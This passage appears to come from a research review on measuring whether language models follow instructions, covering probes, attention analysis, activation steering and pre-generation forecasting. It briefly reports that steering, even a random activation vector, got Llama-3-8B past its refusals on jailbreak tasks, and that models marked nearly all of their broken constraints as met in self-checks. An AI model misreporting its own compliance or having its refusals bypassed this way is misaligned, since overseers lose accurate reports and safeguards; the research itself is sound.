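Constraints don't cause all of this loss, because a model that solved a problem once may fail after any change to the prompt. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to make them as long as the constrained versions. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 92.7% of the reworded problems it had solved before, compared with 86.5% when constraints were added, so rewording alone could account for 7.3 of the 13.5 points it lost. In five of the six models with this control, rewording accounts for about half of the loss or more, though Qi and colleagues describe its effect as negligible.

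In a comparison of attention in seven models on maths problems, wrong answers had higher constraint scores than right ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end of the response. The score can also rise just because the context gets longer, so part of the late rise may be unrelated to failure.

Following a constraint can cause a model to fail a task. One programming task given to Gemini 2.5 Flash specified the name of a function, and a constraint required the word "close" in function or variable names. The model added "close" to the specified function name, which met the constraint but broke the task's naming requirement. A model that made this mistake might well attend to the constraint more than a model that put "close" in a variable name.

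Models generally followed the added constraints even when they did worse at the task. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in maths solutions, the models met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B obeyed bans on features such as commas, lists or the word "the" 94% and 96% of the time, but the quality of their answers collapsed.

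The right and wrong answers in Qi and colleagues' attention analysis therefore probably both met most of their constraints. If so, the analysis mostly compares adherent responses with each other and can't show whether attention tracks adherence. It does show that high attention can come from a response that meets the constraint and solves the task, or from one that meets the constraint at the task's expense. Low attention is also ambiguous, because a model may ignore a constraint or meet it without needing to attend to it much. To separate these cases, researchers would have to grade each response on both the constraint and the task, then compare attention across the four combinations of pass and fail within one instruction type.

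### Does attention explain behaviour?

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. In their experiments, the weights often failed both tests. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest weight to zero and often saw no change in the prediction, although words with high weights generally mattered more than words with low ones.

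Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in "Attention is not not Explanation". The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed worked less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), so they didn't prove that the learned weights were uninformative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some datasets a model did about as well with all its attention weights equal. A task that hardly requires attention is a poor test of whether attention explains a model's behaviour. By 2024, theoretical work still hadn't settled the question, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024).

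The debate mostly concerned small text classifiers, and newer evidence suggests that attention to an instruction does matter in language models. For example, *Instruction Anchor* (2026) reports that models follow an instruction much less often after a researcher cuts attention to the words that state it, while cutting attention to other parts of the prompt has little effect. (Methods such as *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) do the reverse and increase attention to the instruction.)

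A measure of adherence doesn't have to explain anything, as long as it is accurate. But if the attention weights don't reflect the information the model uses, there is less reason to expect a correlation found on one set of prompts to hold on another.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over heads, as Li and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both do, may throw away most of the information. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) looked for the parts of a prompt that influence a response, meaning those whose removal makes the response less probable. Averaged attention was sometimes quite inaccurate at finding them. In one example about a football match, a head in layer 19 attended strongly to the field-goal distances that the answer depended on, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text.

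Their method gives each attention head its own coefficient. They remove random pieces of text from a set of training prompts, measure how the probability of the response changes, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. On new prompts, the weighted sum did about as well as methods that have to remove text every time. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way for regions of an image. These results are a good argument for weighting the heads, but they concern influence, and a constraint can influence a response that still breaks it.

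Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, predicted success for single responses. They treated part of a factual question as a constraint on the answer. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name. For each attention head, they took the highest attention weight on any token of the name just before the model answered. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 numbers per question. A linear probe on these numbers predicted whether the answer would be correct.

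The table gives AUROCs on held-out questions for Llama-2-7B. The model's confidence is the probability that it gave to its own answer.

| Question | Attention probe | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Performer of a song | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Basketball player's year of birth | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Director of a film | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.79 | 0.81 |
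| Location of a headquarters | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Each row contains only one type of question, so the probe can't score well just by recognising the type, as may have happened in Heo and colleagues' forecasts. The rows are therefore better evidence than either group comparison that attention can forecast success. But confidence did better than the probe on five of the seven types, and it requires no training.

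The probe may also be detecting how famous a person is. Attention weights predicted how famous a basketball player was (with a rank correlation of at least 0.65), and models know more about famous people. Fame alone predicted whether a model would give the correct birth year with an AUROC of 0.74. The attention probe scored higher, at 0.81, so fame probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, the correlation between attention and correctness may not carry over to instructions, because fame doesn't apply to an instruction such as a ban on the word "experience", and a model can obey it without recalling any facts.

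Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a single probe on a mixture of question types, and it did nearly as well as the separate probes. But they tested it on the same types, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new kind of constraint.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines something closer to instruction following, in models that control robots. It tested whether attention to the words that distinguish one instruction from the others in a scene was related to how often the robot carried out the instruction. With only 48 pairs of model and instruction, the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

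### A direct comparison on forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides the clearest test of averaged attention. Rana gave 2,500 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, each with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and forbade that word. With greedy decoding, the model used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

One theory is that naming a forbidden word primes the model to write it. If so, the word should get more attention than "Do not" when the model fails. It did in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so the result is not strong support for the theory. A pattern that is common in failures is informative only if it is rarer in successes. An earlier version of Rana's paper lacked the figure for successes, and Li and colleagues' example traces have the same weakness.

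The size of the attention weights didn't distinguish failures from successes either. Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the forbidden word, that word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

Rana's analysis of the model's layers suggests why similar attention can come with different outcomes. On these same prompts, the last layer's attention output lowered the forbidden word's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The other part of the layer, which processes each token alone, raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Most of the difference between successes and failures therefore came from a part of the layer that attention weights don't describe.

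Rana averaged the attention weights over heads, so a probe with a coefficient for each head might still separate failures from successes. The study also covers only one model and one-word answers. For that setting, though, it is good evidence against using a simple average.

### Probabilities with and without the constraint

Rana recommends monitoring probabilities instead of attention. Adding a ban on a word to the prompt should lower the probability that the model answers with that word, but it raised the probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

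This separates failures from successes, but only weakly. As a yes-or-no score, it flags 27% of failures and leaves 87% of successes unflagged. Averaging those two rates gives an AUROC of 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the attention pattern.

P0 alone does better, although it doesn't involve reading the ban. In Rana's figures, there are 62 failures and 942 successes among prompts with P0 below 0.2, 124 and 469 among those from 0.2 to 0.8, and 438 and 465 among those at 0.8 or more. Ranking the prompts by these three groups gives an AUROC of about 0.76. A prompt's difficulty therefore predicts failure fairly well, and any internal signal for forbidden words should have to predict failure better.

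The size of the reduction, P0 minus P1, differs much more between the groups. Where P0 was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. But as Rana points out, part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. When the whole answer is one word and the model selects the most probable token, a high P1 is nearly the same as a violation. In a 500-word CV, the forbidden word could appear anywhere, so its probability at the first token would be very weak evidence of whether the model will use it.

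Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, extend the comparison to every token of a long response and to each constraint separately. They take a finished response and have a second model compute how probable each token is, first with all the constraints in the prompt and then with one removed:

shift = log P(token given all constraints) − log P(token given all constraints except one)

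If a token has a probability of 0.4 with the constraint and 0.1 without it, the shift is log 4, or about 1.4. If a CV contains the banned word "experience", that word might have a probability of 0.01 with the ban and 0.3 without it, for a shift of −3.4. A strongly negative shift would show exactly where the response broke the rule, which an average over attention weights can't do.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the response had to mention "Hardware Components". Removing that constraint lowered the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25, so the constraint had made the word about 77,000 times more probable. The second model needs only the text of the response, so the method could also score responses from closed models.

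However, the shifts measure how much a constraint influences the text, not whether the text follows it. In Qi and colleagues' work, the model's original solution met the constraints before anyone had stated them. Adding them to the prompt might barely change that solution's probability, so the shifts could all be close to zero although the solution adheres perfectly. A response can also break a constraint and still have large positive shifts. In an example from Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a letter with an exact phrase but added a full stop after it. Every word of the phrase would probably have a large positive shift, and only the full stop would count against the response.

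Constraints can also hide each other's effects. If a prompt asks for "valid JSON" and also for "nothing except a JSON object", removing either one changes little because the other still requires JSON, so both seem irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues measured these interactions on 15,450 prompts with five to ten constraints each. They added up the shifts from removing one constraint at a time and compared the total with the shift from removing all of them together. The two figures had opposite signs for 32% of tokens.

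Zheng and colleagues developed the shifts as a training signal and didn't test whether they identify responses that break a constraint. To be useful as a measure, the shifts would have to compare well with a model judge. Computing them for a prompt with ten constraints requires eleven passes over the response, about as much reading as asking a judge of the same size about each constraint separately.

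## Experiments that alter the internal signal

The evidence so far is mostly correlational. On average, a probe score or an attention weight differed between responses that followed an instruction and responses that didn't. Researchers can also change activations or attention weights while a model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. These experiments show that models represent many constraints in a form that affects what they write. But they don't show that reading the same signal would measure adherence, because a model can represent a constraint clearly and still break it.

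### Decoding, pushing and removing

A direction in activation space can relate to adherence in three ways. A probe may predict adherence from it, which means adherence is decodable. Pushing activations along it may make the model adhere more often. Removing it may make the model stop adhering.

A signal can predict whether a model will follow an instruction, change the model's behavior when raised, or change it when removed, and each of these can hold without the others. Suppose one number in the activations is high for prompts that the model will follow, but no later layer uses it. A probe can read that number, but raising or removing it changes nothing. Another number might be the same for every prompt, and so predict nothing, but make the model write in capitals if a researcher raised it far enough. If a model stores the same information twice, removing one copy may leave its behavior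 unchanged even though the model depends on the information.

A signal only has to be decodable to measure adherence, but as with attention weights, one that the model uses is more likely to stay accurate on new prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use what a probe decodes.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

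*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into features and deleted some of them while the model answered whether statements were true. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. However, deleting the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

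### Does the model need what the probe reads?

A common test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see how much worse the model gets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this often fails to remove the information. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, deleted the direction that a probe used to read the answer, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases.

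For example, if the activations are two numbers, (y, y), and the probe uses the first, the deletion leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. The model's performance collapses if it was using the first number and stays the same if it was using the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

Jiang's alternative is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then remove all of them from the running model and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and a task about permutations, deleting a single direction had reduced the model's advantage over guessing by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. In many of these cases, probes still beat chance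 when Jiang stopped at 100 of the layer's 128 directions, so the deletion was incomplete.

The same test would work for an adherence probe, although following a written instruction is much more complicated than these tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara repeatedly deleted directions, but only from their probes' inputs. Heo and colleagues gained two to six points by pushing activations along a direction, which doesn't show that the model needs that direction to follow instructions. A proper test would delete the directions from the running model, confirm with a new probe that adherence is no longer decodable, and count how many instructions the model still follows. It would also need to delete random directions as a control, since deleting enough directions of any kind will damage the model's writing.

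### Vectors made from instructions

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues pushed activations along directions that they derived from instructions. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction, for example to answer in JSON. They then took the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

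v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

Scaling v to length 1 gives a direction u. During generation, they added c × u to the activations at one layer, at every token. For format instructions, they chose c as

c = average reading along u with the instruction − current reading along u

If prompts that ask for JSON average 8 along u and the current token reads 3, c is 5.

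They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 163 prompts about format. Without the instruction in the prompt, about 10% of responses met the constraint by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already met 60% to 90% of the constraints, and steering clearly helped two of the four. (Where no layer had helped on validation prompts, they didn't steer at all.)

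Output length fell gradually as the steering weight increased. Phi-3's plot for a film ran to 324 words without steering, 203 with a weight of 10, 81 with 20 and 23 with 40. For word inclusion, a separate vector was computed for each word from only 20 requests, and the two models tested used the requested words more often with steering.

When the same method was applied to word exclusion, the vector for "leave this word out" often made the forbidden word more probable. Stolfo and colleagues got better results by subtracting the vector for including the word. So the instruction "Do not use the word *experience*" may leave a trace in the activations much like that of the word itself. A score that rose with this trace would show that the prompt mentions "experience", and could be highest when the model is about to write it.

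None of these vectors depended on whether the model obeyed either, because the averages included prompts whose instructions the model later broke. A prompt that asks for JSON should therefore score high along u whether or not the model produces it, so u is a reasonable detector of the instruction but a doubtful measure of adherence.

Vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 also steered the base versions, which had no training in following instructions. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a probe after a model update, since the tuned model evidently retains some of the base model's directions. But steering can still raise adherence with a vector that points only roughly the right way, whereas a probe gives wrong results if an update shifts all its scores and nobody changes the cut-off.

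### Steering on a harder benchmark

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well steering can replace a written instruction. The five constraints were lowercase text, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the exact closing sentence "Hope this helps!". The steered models saw only the user's question. Each response had to pass a program's check, and a model judge assessed whether it was coherent and answered the question. The table gives average success over the five constraints.

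| What the researchers added | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Difference between averages | 38.0% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
| A probe's direction | 39.3% | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| The instruction in the prompt | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |

No other steering method exceeded 39.3% on any model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the idea from earlier work that fitted probes give the best directions for detection, while differences between averages give the best directions for steering. These results don't support that idea for instructions, since the probe's direction steered slightly better in two of the three models.

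Every steering method scored 0% on the fixed closing sentence. Stolfo and colleagues also had trouble with closing phrases, and thought the average lost the details because each prompt asked for a different phrase. That can't be the reason here, because every prompt asked for "Hope this helps!". My best guess is timing, since constant steering may be unable to delay the sentence until the response is nearly finished.

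A written instruction, like a steering vector, can affect a model's output only through its activations. Prompting beats the best steering method by 56 to 63 points, so a fixed vector captures only part of what the instruction changes. A probe that reads one direction may also miss the rest.

### Boosting attention to the instruction

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues altered attention instead, in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. Their method, InstaBoost, adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer, before the model converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. This multiplies each instruction token's weight relative to the other tokens by M = e^B. If the instruction had a share p of a head's attention, its new share is

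M × p / (M × p + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and M at 9, the share rises to 50%.

These experiments tested Llama-3-8B on 15 tasks, most of which involved personas, emotions or safety rather than constraints that a program can check. The table shows average success for five groups of tasks. For jailbreak tasks, success means getting past the model's refusals.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Toxicity |
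|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Instruction only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| InstaBoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Random vector added to activations | 25.5% | 3.3% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Attention to the instruction clearly affects some kinds of behaviour, so the attention readouts are not just by-products. But a random vector beat InstaBoost and every other method on jailbreaks. If almost any disturbance can stop a model from refusing, a direction that does so need not represent anything about the instruction.

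Too much attention to the instruction can also make a response worse. SpotLight, a rival method, sets a minimum share of attention for the instruction. When that minimum was 40%, a model told to sound sad while defining art wrote only about being sad and didn't answer the question.

### Models that represent a constraint and break it

The car-wash study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, also compares detection with behaviour directly. It uses 100 scenarios, each with a version where the hidden requirement applies and one where it doesn't. The probes told the versions apart with high accuracy (94.5% in Qwen3-14B), though this is less impressive because the versions differ in their text. The probe's score correlated only weakly with how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the shortcut (rank correlation of 0.13 in Qwen3-14B and 0.22 in GPT-OSS-20B), so it would be nearly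 useless as a measure of adherence.

Copying activations in Qwen3-14B shifted the balance by 6.4 nats, but copying the same vector into the version of the prompt without the requirement shifted it by only 0.84 nats. This suggests that the vector's effect depended on the rest of the prompt and that the vector did not simply contain the finished answer.

The same operation had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, and the paper concludes that the model has the information but doesn't use it in its decision. I'm more cautious, because the researchers replaced only one vector in one layer. When they stated the requirement in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the model can evidently use the information by some route that the copied vector didn't affect.

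Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found a similar gap without reading any activations. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, while a scripted user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. After Kruthof fixed a length limit that had cut off some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements, every run under pressure passed the test with at least 80% accuracy.

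Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, found that the proposals stretched or broke at least one constraint in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases Opus found were mild, with a constraint stretched rather than broken. But people who rated 109 of the runs found outright violations in 36.6% of those under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those with a single request.

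The brief was still in the conversation when the models restated it, so the test shows that the constraints remained available to them but doesn't measure memory. A probe for the constraints' presence would very likely have given high scores to both good and bad proposals. Asking the models to check themselves didn't help. Of the 229 stretched or broken constraints in the models' own final checklists, the models marked 223 as met and flagged none.

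### Reading the constraint's effect

Every prompt in Rana's experiments with one-word answers banned a word, so the presence of a ban couldn't distinguish obedience from failure. Rana looked for the difference by copying activations at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time, from a run without the ban into the run with it. If the ban had been suppressing the word through those activations, replacing them should make the word more probable.

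Copying activations from the first 18 layers of a run without the ban into a run with it changed the banned word's probability by less than 0.01. In prompts where the model obeyed, copying from layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24 on average. Where it disobeyed, copying from layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more probable. The largest rise, 0.38 at layer 27, is uninformative because that is the last layer, and replacing its output necessarily reproduces the probabilities without the ban. The two groups therefore differed in how the ban had changed the activations, and in prompts where the model obeyed, most of that change appeared only just before the output.

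As with Zheng and colleagues' shifts, the size of the effect isn't enough by itself to predict success. The ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 in 54% of successes and 40% of failures. Used as a yes-or-no score, that threshold gives an AUROC of only 0.57. The model will probably still use the word if a ban cuts its probability from 0.95 to 0.60, but probably won't if a ban cuts it from 0.05 to 0.01, even though the first cut is much larger. An internal measure of adherence therefore has to capture whether the constraint's effect is large enough to overcome what the model would otherwise write.

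For a one-word answer, this is close to reading the output probability. A long response is harder because small probabilities add up. If the word "experience" has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of a CV's 500 tokens, the CV has a 0.999^500, or 61%, chance of not containing it. At 0.01% per token, that chance is 95%.

A formal tone has no single word to track, so a probe would have to learn the constraint's effect from graded examples. Researchers could test the probe by sampling many responses to one prompt and checking whether it separates the formal ones from the informal ones. Because every response has the same prompt, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the prompt contains the constraint.

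## What scoring before generation saves

Measuring adherence on one prompt takes up to three steps: the model reads the prompt, the model writes a response, and a grader checks it. A pre-generation score avoids the writing and the grading, while a probe or attention readout on a finished response avoids only the grading.

### Where the cost lies

How much computation a signal saves depends on how the constraint would otherwise be graded. Suppose a request for a CV has 50 tokens and the response has 500. If the constraint is a formal tone, the judge might be a model of the same size that reads 700 tokens (the request, the response and its own instructions) and writes 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so the token count approximates the computation used.

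| How adherence is measured | Tokens, program-checked constraint | Tokens, judged constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Output grading | 550 | 1,450 |
| Probe on the finished response | 550 | 550 |
| Pre-generation score | 50 | 50 |

When the instruction forbids a word, writing the response accounts for 91% of the cost of output grading, and the string search costs almost nothing. Scoring before generation saves that 91%, while probing the finished response saves almost nothing. When the instruction asks for a formal tone, the judge accounts for 62% of the cost. Probing the finished response saves that 62%, and scoring before generation saves 97% because it also avoids writing the response.

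The savings in time can be larger, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one after another. The probe itself adds very little computation. Llama 3.1 8B does about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on one activation vector does about 8,000. Reading attention weights can add more overhead, since fast inference software usually avoids storing them.

A forecast saves even more when estimating a prompt's chance of success, which otherwise takes many responses to the same prompt. For example, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that, in number forecasting, a probe predicted the next value in a series about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

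These savings depend on nobody needing the response. That is true of a benchmark, where the model writes responses only so that they can be graded. In deployment, a user who asks for a CV needs the model to write it whatever the score. Scoring before generation then saves generation only if the score changes what happens next, for example by sending the request to another model.

### Forecasting only when confident

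In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May measured how much generation they could save by predicting a model's answer in advance. They had Llama 3.1 8B classify texts, such as reviews as positive or negative, by writing an explanation and then an answer. A linear probe read the last token of the prompt at layer 18 of 32 and predicted the answer the model would give. If the probe was confident, they used its prediction and the model wrote nothing. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answer.

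They used separate validation examples to choose the lowest confidence cut-off at which at least 90% of the predictions above it matched the model's eventual answer. For instance, if predictions above 0.7 match 86% of the time and those above 0.8 match 91%, the cut-off falls between the two. If no cut-off reaches 90%, the probe always defers to the model. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that limit how often a classifier is wrong, provided that new cases resemble the validation cases.

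On 27 classification datasets, this cut inference compute, counted as the number of times the model had to run to produce a token, by 65% on average. The smallest reduction was 4.7%. Accuracy against the correct answers fell by at most 1.34 percentage points, and on average it rose slightly. Ashok and May attribute the rise to the model being more likely to be wrong in the cases where the probe mispredicted its answer.

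They also trained and calibrated probes on other datasets for the same kind of task. The average saving rose to 81%, but accuracy now fell by an average of 2.3 points. So the probes deferred less often on unfamiliar data, when they should have deferred more often.

Format adherence was much harder to forecast. Ashok and May took questions from three datasets and asked for answers either in exactly three numbered points or in JSON with specified fields. The probes had more success with the numbered points. For JSON, they made confident forecasts in only a little over 8% of cases on two datasets and in none on the third. Those forecasts were correct at least 84% of the time, below the 90% target.

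With 1,000 JSON prompts, such a probe would judge about 80 before the model answers and get up to 13 of them wrong. Those mistakes would move the estimated adherence rate by at most 1.3 points, so the design is fairly safe, but it saves only about 8% of the writing because the model would still have to answer the other 920 prompts. The 84% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the model produced valid JSON.

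The gap between classification and JSON makes sense. A model can often classify a review as positive or negative from the review alone, and the explanation it then writes may seldom change the answer. But a JSON object's validity depends on every bracket and field name the model has yet to write.

### Sending a request to a cheaper model

Forecasts can also save money when several models could handle a request. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained a separate pre-generation probe for each of five options: two 7B models, and GPT-OSS-20B with low, medium or high reasoning effort. Each problem went to the option with the highest value of

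predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where the cost lies between 0 and 1 and λ sets how much it matters. With λ at 0.3, a cheap model with a predicted success of 0.85 and a cost of 0.1 gets 0.82. An expensive model with 0.95 and a cost of 1 gets 0.65, so the cheap model receives the problem. On a harder problem, the predictions might be 0.40 and 0.90. The values are then 0.37 and 0.60, and the expensive model receives it.

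On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% at 37% lower cost according to the paper, although its dollar figures ($1.15 and $1.75) work out to 34%. On the easier GSM8K, the router chose a 7B model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the cost. Comparing the models' average scores would be enough to show this, without a probe for each problem.

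These probes predict success at maths and code, not instruction following. A similar router could send a request to a stronger model when a cheaper one is likely to break a constraint, but this would help only if the probe can predict which requests will fail among those with the same type of instruction. If it only detects the type, a fixed rule such as "send every request with forbidden words to the larger model" would work just as well.

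Forecasts also tend to be weakest where they would save the most compute. A model that reasons at length before answering uses the most compute, but as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Using a small neural network as the probe brought it back up to 0.76, though the network predicted success rates less well than the linear probe. Ashok and May also found that probes were less accurate on longer responses, but the correlation was very weak (about −0.06).

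### What the labels cost

The 70% saving appears to cover only the cost of answering the test problems. To train their probes, Lugoloobi and colleagues first had to collect answers and check them. At each level of reasoning effort, they sampled five answers from GPT-OSS-20B for each of the 7,500 training and validation problems in MATH, or 37,500 answers. The 5,000 test problems also took five answers each, or 25,000. The labels therefore cost more than the router saved in the experiment. At a 70% saving, the router would have to handle more than 10,000 problems to recover the cost of the labels for the highest reasoning effort alone.

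Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, write the total cost as

total time = set-up time + number of evaluations × time per evaluation

The researchers wanted to track a model's abilities during training by testing each saved version (a checkpoint) on maths, code and knowledge questions. Generating and grading the answers took 0.78 hours per checkpoint for OLMo 3 7B, while a probe took 0.05 hours. The probe was 15.6 times as fast for the base model, 61.4 times as fast for the version trained to follow instructions, and 231.8 times as fast for the reasoning version, which writes much longer answers.

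The set-up time includes generating and grading answers to about 29,500 training questions. If each took as long as one of the 17,500 test questions, labelling took about 1.3 hours. The probe saves 0.73 hours per checkpoint, so by the second checkpoint it would have saved more time than the labelling took, not counting the time to train it. But the labels used eight sampled answers per question. If the 0.78 hours for the test questions covers only one answer per question, labelling took about 10.5 hours, and the probe would not make up that time until around the fifteenth checkpoint.

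A linear probe was not good enough for this, with an average AUROC of 0.58 over the six benchmarks. A small transformer that reads the model's activations at every layer averaged 0.79, and one trained after 200,000 steps still averaged 0.75 on the final checkpoint. A developer may therefore not need a new probe for every checkpoint of the same training run, though a separately trained model would need one.

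Scoring adherence takes extra grading because probes have transferred poorly to new instruction types. IFEval has 25 types, so training a probe for each on 200 graded responses would take 5,000 responses from every model, about nine times the 541 that the benchmark requires. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough for one probe, so 200 may be too few.

Labels take even more work to collect when violations are rare, but a probe may not need many examples of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten examples of each. Using hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples, rather than only as many as there were rare ones, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, but this gain nearly vanished with 50 or more rare examples.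 Larger models also seemed to need fewer rare examples.

If this holds for adherence, collecting ten violations to train the probe would take about 240 responses at GPT-5's failure rate on IFEval, compared with about 2,400 for a hundred. But a subtle lapse in tone may be harder for a language model to recognise than spam. Testing the probe would still require many violations, because an AUROC of 0.8 measured on only ten could easily be wrong by 0.1.

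### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes to monitor Gemini, which gives a better idea of real costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag user prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The paper notes that monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier, and performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

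The combined system used the probe's score when it was very high or very low and sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Another setting had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

These figures describe the detection of harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an adherence probe would be. They show that running a probe on every conversation is practical and takes very little compute. Developing a probe takes more resources. Kramár and colleagues had security experts label many of the examples, and training on very long prompts increased the compute required 22-fold.

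In their tests, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, where a few harmful sentences hardly changed the average. The probe they chose averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, and it missed only 3%. A forbidden word in a 500-word CV is also a small part of the text, so a probe like this might catch it more often than one that reads only the last token.

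For adherence, the benefit of such a system would depend heavily on the probe's AUROC. Suppose 5% of responses violate a constraint and a judge checks the 8% that the probe ranks as most suspicious. If the scores of adherent and violating responses both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the judge would check only about 37% of the violations with an AUROC of 0.8, and about 74% with an AUROC of 0.95.

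### Scoring everything and grading a sample

A score that takes little compute can help estimate an adherence rate even if it is often wrong about single responses, but its average isn't reliable on its own. Liu and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights. The model's true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's forecast fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked questions by how likely the model was to get them right almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76.

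A better design scores every response, grades a random sample, and uses the grades to correct the average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the form that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, analyse, the estimate is

estimated rate = average grade in the sample + λ × (average score of ungraded responses − average score of graded responses)

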